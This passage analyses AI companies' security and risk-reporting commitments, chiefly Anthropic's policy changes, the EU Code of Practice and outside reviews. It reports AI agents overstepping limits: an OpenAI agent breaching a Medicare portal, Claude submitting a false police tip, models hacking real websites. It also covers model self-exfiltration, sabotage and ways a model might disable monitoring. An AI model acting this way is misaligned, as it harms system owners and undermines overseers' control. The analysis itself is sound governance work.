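Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, which makes the word misleading. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A junior engineer with that access counts as sophisticated, even with little hacking skill. The standard therefore still covered employees who would have to break into those systems, but not those who had access or could request it.

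Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capabilities that required the standard. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. For models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, it saw the main danger as the AI system itself sabotaging the company's work, which does not require stolen weights.

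The first reason is weaker than it looks, because having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit the damage. One employee could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic cannot recall copied weights, though it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it. The second reason is better, because if the model is the likely saboteur, monitoring what it does inside the company is more useful than searching employees' belongings.

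Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong shortly afterwards that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He added that the change would not be minor if a large share of technical staff had access to systems that process weights.

Anthropic recorded the amendment in the policy's public changelog and kept a duty to control what it called basic insider risk. It also said it would keep strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher standards. But Greenblatt's point about timing is hard to answer, because a standard written in advance is meant to constrain the company when meeting it becomes inconvenient. If Anthropic had concluded months earlier that the old requirement was unnecessary, it could have changed the requirement then, when no release depended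 on the change.

### What Anthropic promises now

The 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced the detailed requirements of ASL-3 with commitments, goals and recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company not to weaken its protections, but no longer lists criteria such as the staffing estimate. Most of the company's plans for better security are in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of targets that the policy requires it to maintain.

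| Item | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Commitment | Continuous |
| Keep a roadmap, and report whether the company meets its goals | Commitment | Continuous |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats | Goal | 1 January 2027 |
| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | Goal | 1 July 2027 |
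| Research into much stronger security | Goal, which Anthropic says it broadly achieved | 30 September 2026 |
| Reach roughly RAND's SL4 | Recommendation for the whole industry | When models reach higher thresholds |
| Prevent even the most privileged insiders from misusing models | Recommendation for the whole industry | When AI can automate AI research |

In the introduction, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", but it words some of them like commitments. In its table of planned safeguards, for example, it writes that it "will" achieve central monitoring. If it misses the January date, it will have to say so publicly, but it will not have broken its policy.

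Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the remaining commitments hardly deserve the name either, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. This criticism is fair for release decisions but less fair for the security commitment, because a company that removed an existing control would at least know it had done so. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, though, because Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its defences to attackers.

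The logging goal applies to more of the company than any other item on the list. Anthropic describes it as moving toward an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI systems would search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This would cover the employees whom Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in 2025. A complete record would offer a way to notice if someone entitled to use the weights began to do something strange with them.

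Central logging could also make staff less willing to report breaches. Records that show who copied a model might also show who looked up a customer's settings just before an anonymous complaint about that customer. Anthropic could reduce this problem by restricting who may search the records and for what purpose. A good first step would be a rule against using them to identify whistleblowers.

The research goal is a useful test of how the company assesses its own work. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old targets, shows that the company began two "moonshot" projects in the spring of 2026. One was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The other was a way to verify that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an intruder had altered the model.

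In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the isolation project from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on general security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into use. It had not focused on physical protection, but considered the substance of the goal "broadly achieved". It judged that it had fully achieved the verification goal, with a working prototype and a related system for signing internal traffic that had already caught one harmless fault.

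"Broadly achieved" is a generous verdict on a project that left out its physical part. Outsiders can see this because Anthropic published the original goal, the delay and the result. If the plan had been private, they would not have known it had a deadline.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic may meet its largest goal, the general security improvements, too late. It considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, and names central monitoring and the moonshot research among them, but not the general security improvements, whose target date is July 2027. If AI systems do reach that level in early 2027, Anthropic could have models valuable enough for a state to mount a major operation to steal them, several months before it has finished strengthening the systems that hold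 them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, requires a "High" standard of security for models with High capability. OpenAI organises the standard by type of control, such as access management, secure software development and independent audits. It is therefore easier to check whether a control exists than to tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

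Google DeepMind takes nearly the opposite approach. In its February 2025 framework, it matched each capability threshold to one of RAND's levels, so a reader knows roughly which attackers Google has in mind. It recommended SL2 for several kinds of misuse, and levels up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But Google referred to the principles behind RAND's levels, not to RAND's lists of specific controls, and presented the levels as recommendations for the whole field. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. The September 2025 revision of the framework also uses RAND's levels.

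Google's condition is similar to the one Anthropic adopted a year later for SL4. Both companies argue that one careful developer cannot make the world safe while others leave comparable models unprotected. The argument holds for theft, since a thief who wants a dangerous model will take the easiest one to steal. It is weaker for the leading developer, whose best model has no equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this, promising to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

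OpenAI's version is the firmest of the three as written, because it requires the controls whether or not competitors adopt them first. Google's is the clearest about what good security would achieve. Until the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy combined these strengths: version 2.2 had both a list of attackers and a binding requirement.

### The Code's Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires adequate cybersecurity for a company's models and physical infrastructure. It divides this work into two measures.

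Under Measure 6.1, the company writes a Security Goal naming the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now and will probably do later. The Code defines the non-state outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's description of the outside attackers at SL3.

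Under Measure 6.2, the company puts protections in place, including those in Appendix 4, to meet the goal. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The duty also ends for any model whose weights the company publishes or securely deletes. It therefore applies to each model separately, but the company will usually have to keep the whole programme running for its best model, even when it no longer has to protect its older ones.

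Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives in five parts and gives at least one measure for achieving each objective. One way to sort the objectives is by whether a company would have to repeat the work for a second model.

| Part | Measures that protect a particular model | Measures that protect the company |
|---|---|---|
| General measures | None | Multi-factor login, separate guest networks, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular software updates |
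| Stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts about unauthorised copying, encryption in storage and transport, protected hardware during use | Restricted entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, with regular inspections |
| Access interfaces | Access only for approved people and software, with checks at least every six months; security reviews of software that can reach the weights; limits on output | None |
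| Insider threats | Sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out; checks for tampering with training data | Background checks; training in how to recognise and report insider threats |
| Assurance | None | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, integrity tests for staff, monitoring of all networks and devices, a team that responds to alerts |

On this count, 14 of the objectives protect the company and 11 protect particular models. A few could fit in either group. For example, a company needs only one register of copies but must add every new model to it. Background checks are tied to the weights because they apply to people who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased models, but the company checks each person once, not once per model.

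CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code could influence practice worldwide because companies have to implement it "at the model level" and are unlikely to train a separate model for each market. The Code could also influence security practice worldwide, because it would make no sense for a developer to install updates only on the laptops of people who work on its European product.

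### Whether the Code conflicts with ASL-3

Anthropic signed the Code two months after excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its own ASL-3 standard covers. The Code defines insider threats broadly, and its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Many of these people would have the kind of access that puts them outside the scope of ASL-3.

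The measures themselves do not conflict. Anthropic could check its employees' backgrounds, train them and test their integrity without claiming that these steps would stop a determined senior researcher. Its exclusion of such people meant only that a voluntary standard did not require protection against them, and the company could still provide some.

Anthropic would conflict with the Code if it used the ASL-3 list of attackers as its Security Goal. The Code requires the goal to include insiders and the protections to meet the goal. A company that named insiders but left out everyone able to use the weights would exclude most of the people the Code seems meant to cover. Anthropic can avoid this by writing a broader goal in the separate documents it keeps for regulators. The AI Office can check, because signatories must report their security goals and protections to it for each model.

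The two texts disagree more clearly about AI systems. One of Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion was that sabotage by a model does not involve stolen weights. The Code treats such sabotage as an insider threat in its own right, so a company cannot leave it out of the security programme for that reason. Anthropic's plan to search its records for worrying behaviour by AI insiders suggests that the company has since moved closer to the Code's view.

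### Two incidents in October 2026

Security duties usually focus on model weights, as in the 2023 White House pledge and the cybersecurity item in California's SB 53. Two incidents in October 2026 involved other information.

The first was at Anthropic. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, found ways into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach any model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

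*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) traced the intrusion to third-party software. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

Anthropic did not fail by the aim of ASL-3, which was to prevent the theft of model weights. The barriers between the business systems and the weights apparently held, which is mildly encouraging. But this is weak evidence of how strong those barriers are, because Cathedral's researchers had no reason to go as far as a real thief would.

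Some measures that companies adopt to protect weights also apply to the intrusion. Version 2.2 required regular reviews of suppliers' security even under the lower ASL-2 standard. Version 3.4 recommends central controls on third-party applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft of weights, and Anthropic says it expects to meet that recommendation continuously. The Code is broader still, because its first general objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the network and does not mention weights. But a signatory could argue that a break-in to its personnel software did not breach Commitment 6, because the purpose of that commitment is to keep the risks from stolen or misused models acceptable.

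The second incident was at OpenAI, where prosecutors charged an engineer with secretly installing a recording device, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, adds that OpenAI staff found the device about two days after it was installed. The room was for executives, and prosecutors say the engineer was not authorised to enter it. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

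A duty to protect model weights hardly covers a microphone hidden in an executive meeting room. The Code calls for inspections to find unauthorised devices, but only at sites such as data centres, as part of protecting the systems that hold weights, and a meeting room is probably not such a site. The Code's training requirement is more relevant, because employees who know how to recognise an insider threat may notice one anywhere in the building. The sweeps for surveillance devices in Anthropic's non-binding plans of October 2024 fit best. Anthropic proposed them to protect weights, but they would also find microphones planted for other purposes.

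The information at risk in that room may have been as valuable as a model. Executives may discuss the kind of algorithmic secrets that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried could be stolen, and encrypting a model's weights does not protect those conversations.

Legislators could extend the duty to cover important research secrets as well as weights. But researchers carry those secrets in their heads and need to discuss them, sometimes with people outside the company. A broad rule would give employers another reason to punish staff for talking to an evaluator such as METR, which is roughly what Korbak says happened to him. A better rule would name the kinds of secret it covers and require the company to tell its researchers in writing what they may share with evaluators.

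## Company-wide risk reports and incident reporting

When a company guards its secrets well, outsiders depend more on what it chooses to publish about its own risks. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to add specified safeguards or pause if a model crossed a threshold. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and actions together. Regular reports under the EU's Code of Practice each cover a single model, but the Code also requires companies to report serious incidents within days, whether or not they are about to release anything.

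### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage important work. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made risk reports a regular duty and extended them from one model to the whole company.

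The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As with security, Anthropic's plans are more modest than its recommendations.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the world may be no safer. Anthropic thought it could be less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

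Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

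The collective action argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a competitor already sells a model without safeguards that helps people make biological weapons, withdrawing a second one does little to stop them. But if Anthropic's model sabotages the company's safety research, that harm adds to any harm from competitors' models, and a pause at Anthropic could prevent it.

### The objection, and GovAI's assessment

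Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced firm conditions with a process. Under the old rule, the company would have broken its word if it carried on after a model passed a threshold without the safeguards in place. Now it can conclude that a risk is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with its policy. Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

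Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, had a similar concern. They think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic saw the danger as serious, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a report would provoke the same reaction, even if Anthropic concluded in it that the risk was unacceptable.

One reply is that the old conditions were less firm than they looked. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it widened the exception to any case where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. With several companies at the frontier, that could easily have happened. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund point out that many people thought the pause was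 binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, though it believed it would then have lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in return. They prefer the third, and their opinion of the rewrite went from rather negative to more positive. They add that its overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and whether other companies use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

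The comparison leaves out a fourth option, in which Anthropic would have kept a few firm conditions that depend only on its own conduct. For example, it could have promised to pause if its existing ASL-3 protections failed. Williams and Freund suggest parts of this option elsewhere. They propose a minimum level of staffing for Anthropic's safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain capability, and Anthropic could adopt either regardless of what its competitors do.

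Anthropic kept some conditions, but they depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every developer of a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until it matches their protections. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

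Anthropic's record on its roadmap goals since February is mixed. According to the roadmap's October update, the company met its goal for automated attacks on its own safeguards more than two months early, and its system matched or beat the best human attacker in all 24 comparisons. In the same update, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which concerned making its models behave as it intends. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned, and said it wanted more time to decide which goals were useful.

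Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because one developer's pause might achieve little. Its decision nine months later, in November, to pause general releases of new advanced models also complicates that argument, because it judged that a limited pause of its own was worthwhile.

### How a Risk Report works

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic produces a Risk Report in seven steps:

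1. It sets a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication.
2. It lists the models to cover. These are all its public models, and any internal models that pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. An internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy always counts.
3. For each kind of catastrophe, staff describe how it might happen, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place.
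4. They estimate the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify it.
5. They look back at departures from the safeguards in the previous report, decisions to start using new models internally, and missed roadmap goals.
6. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, joined by the board and the trust if competitors' risks play a major role.
7. Anthropic publishes a version with redactions, and discloses each one with a brief reason where it can.

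The fifth step contributes most to making this a report on the company, because an honest look back should reveal problems that testing a model will not, such as staff switching off a safeguard for a month.

The coverage date makes it easier to write a thorough report but delays disclosure. If a safeguard fails the day after that date, Anthropic can leave the failure out of the report it publishes 30 days later, and the next report may not appear for another six months, so the public could wait almost seven months to read about it. Anthropic has to report sooner on a new internal model if it decides that the model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

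The second step is narrower than in version 3.0, which included internal models that posed greater risks of any of the four kinds Anthropic tracks. Chemical and biological weapons no longer count for this purpose, so an internal model that was unusually good at helping to make them, but otherwise unremarkable, would not have to appear. This is reasonable only if few people can use internal models and the company watches them closely.

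### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must have an outside organisation review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". The public version is significantly redacted if a reader could not meaningfully judge from it whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each decide that this is the case. The trust can also request a review at any time.

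The first condition is very demanding. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. To cross it, the model must be able to replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If computing power and research methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and fitting two years' progress into one would make it 81-fold.

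In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically while other obstacles slow it down. The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic argued that steady progress would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The amendment took effect a week before the coverage date of the August report.

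When a review is compulsory, the reviewer gets the full report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They can't publish confidential details, but they can criticise Anthropic's reasoning, its redactions and its conduct during the review.

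Anthropic employees who have read the full report are supposed to provide another check, because they can object if the public version leaves out too much. In July, Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people. It said the company was growing and some information relevant to risk was too sensitive to share so widely.

Both reasons are good, since a secret shared with thousands of people is likely to leak. But a misleading redaction would matter most in the most sensitive passages, and far fewer employees can now spot one there. Anthropic doesn't specify who chooses the 200 employees. The check would be stronger if the group had to include safety researchers who had not worked on the report.

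### The February and August reports

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy in February, assessed the company's "activities as a whole". It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and rated four risks.

| Risk | Rating in February | What changed by August |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotaging an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low |
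| AI automating research in fields such as AI itself | Very low | Still low, with signs of faster progress |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected the February rating to low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic had redefined the threshold in May |

Anthropic did not have to get its first report reviewed, but it arranged a review of the section on automated research as a pilot. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

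Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50 percent", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

Five of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The mistake did not affect the conclusion, but only a reviewer who could question Anthropic about its survey was likely to find it.

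The second report came out on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model apparently more powerful than any it sold. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 percent of the problems in a test drawn from real problems at the company, while Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3 percent. Anthropic associates a score of 85 percent with replacing its researchers. The public might never have heard of Model 2 under a rule that applied only to releases.

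Mowshowitz had doubted the value of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one. Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to, including simple ways in which a model might disable its monitoring. He was less impressed by the ratings. He was inclined to call the misalignment risk medium, and noted that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Without them, a reader can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much.

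The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that most of the press had missed the most serious disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Since 2024, the policy had allowed other controls in place of the classifiers for internal use and trusted users, so this was not necessarily a breach. But Anthropic listed the classifiers among its protections in February 2026, when they were still not running on these conversations, and it later accepted that its rating had been too low.

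The correction counts in the new system's favor because Anthropic found the gap and published it, as a look back is meant to ensure. It also counts against the system, since the first report was wrong about the company's own practices and readers learned of the gap only about four months after it closed. METR could not have caught the error because it had not reviewed the sections on weapons.

### More access, and more redactions

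Outside reviewers have since gained much better access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its findings. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

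The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This seems to be the same threshold that makes a model highly capable, since Anthropic's August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes that one as a potential early warning. If so, Anthropic's own reading of a disputed threshold helped determine whether outside review was compulsory. METR was able to disagree because Anthropic had voluntarily invited it to review the report.

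Evaluators with better access to a company may rely on evidence that readers can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible aim for a company worried about a race. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts they have to trust METR on.

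### Model Reports under the Code

The Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. In the report, the company describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and states what would undermine that explanation. One report may cover several models if the company can't explain one without the others.

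The company has to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a major change to the model. For its most capable models on the market, it also has to provide an update at least every six months. It can skip this six-month update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

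| | Anthropic's Risk Report | The Code's Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's models and actions together | Usually one model |
| When it is due | Every three to six months | At release, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Models used only inside the company | Included if they pose much greater risks of certain kinds | No report until the company puts the model on the market |
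| Main reader | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, with almost no redactions |
| Status | Voluntary | A way of meeting legal duties |

Each would have handled Anthropic's 2026 disclosures differently. Model 2 would probably not have received a Model Report, because Anthropic did not plan to release it. Under the Code, Anthropic might have disclosed the missing classifiers sooner, since learning that its main protection against biological misuse was off for many users would give a company reason to doubt the justification in its Model Report. The company would then have to send the AI Office an updated report within a reasonable time, though the public might not see it.

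### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, rather than only at releases or on fixed dates. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
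| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It covers what the company knows about the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them, so the company can meet the first deadline before it understands the cause. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

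### An Australian government portal and a false police tip

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

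The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to a duty of earlier notice. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June and the breach counted as serious, a report was due within days. OpenAI might have argued that the breach was not serious because its effects were minor or, if the agent was still being tested, that EU law exempts research done before a model goes on the market. Even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels. The national authorities the Code refers to are European, so Australia would have learned of the breach only if someone chose to tell it.

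A Risk Report would not have helped much either. It might have described the breach to the public months later, but the people running the portal needed to know at once so they could fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent had accessed.

The second case caused less harm and is harder to fit under any existing duty. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

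None of the Code's four kinds of harm covers a tip that nobody acted on. SB 53 doesn't cover it either, because it counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for reporting incidents, and its next Risk Report was not due until between November 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under these texts to tell the police, and disclosed the incident earlier than its policy required.

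Much of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident does not shorten this delay, and it gives a careless company a reason not to look, much as capability thresholds can discourage testing. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to have methods for finding incidents, such as following police and media reports. Following those reports would not have worked here, because the police had no reason to connect a spam message with Anthropic.

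Anthropic was also slow to notice incidents other than the tip. Mowshowitz writes that its models had unintended internet access during a very large number of test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The central records Anthropic plans to complete by January 2027 would probably shorten such delays more than a stricter deadline would.

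Investigating an incident can also reveal things that routine tests miss. In its assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic examined a case in which Mythos 5 attacked a real target while repeatedly saying it believed it was in a simulation. When the company edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked. Anthropic published the transcript so other researchers could study it.

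A duty that covered both cases would apply whenever a company learned that its model had acted on somebody else's system without permission, however small the harm. The company would have to tell both the system's owner and a regulator. Companies would reasonably object to writing a full report every time a model submitted a web form without permission, so they could report trivial cases in a monthly list. But if a model acted on a health data portal, the company should tell the portal's operator the same day.

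## What the EU AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents and its measures on responsible officers and security rest mainly on Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, that article has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. It sets four duties but does not mention a responsible officer, a board committee or a channel for staff to report breaches. The experts who drafted the Code derived those from more general wording, and critics argue that the drafters went further than the Act allows.

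### The four duties in Article 55

The article applies when a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. In a statement published with the final text of the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would qualify. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the European Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

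The Code cites Article 55(1) as a whole, so the table below matches the Code's commitments to the four duties by subject.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the Code adds for the company as a whole |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people attack it | Little, because the tests remain model-level |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources | A safety framework (Commitment 1); responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture (Commitment 8) |
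| (c) Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | A permanent process for finding and reporting incidents (Commitment 9) |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | A Security Goal and protections across the company (Commitment 6) |

The Act does not even require these companies to write a safety framework. That duty comes from the Code.

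The risk duty has the widest wording of the four. It covers risks from the development of models as well as from their release and use, and it refers to models in the plural. A lawyer could read it as a duty to manage the risks of everything the company is building, though the plural only weakly supports that reading because legislators often write general rules in the plural.

The incident duty shows more clearly how a rule about one event can become a permanent duty on the company. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states in its recitals that the information that could explain an incident is often scattered. The company may have lost or overwritten some of that information by the time it learns of the incident. It therefore needs a record-keeping system before anything goes wrong, although Article 55 does not mention one.

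### From a recital to a risk officer

Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk, cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 as its legal sources. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot create duties by themselves.

*Recital 114* of the Act (European Commission online edition) says that companies should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its examples of how to do this include risk-management policies "such as accountability and governance processes".

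The drafters therefore reason that Article 55 requires a company to mitigate systemic risk, the recital offers governance processes as one way of doing it, and Commitment 8 specifies what those processes should be. The EU's legislators approved the article and the recital. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the detail in Commitment 8, after several rounds of comments from companies and civil society.

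One of the Code's four working groups dealt only with "governance risk mitigation", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Signing, and refusing to sign

The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a company may rely on it to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that met such a standard would be presumed to have complied with the duties the standard covers.

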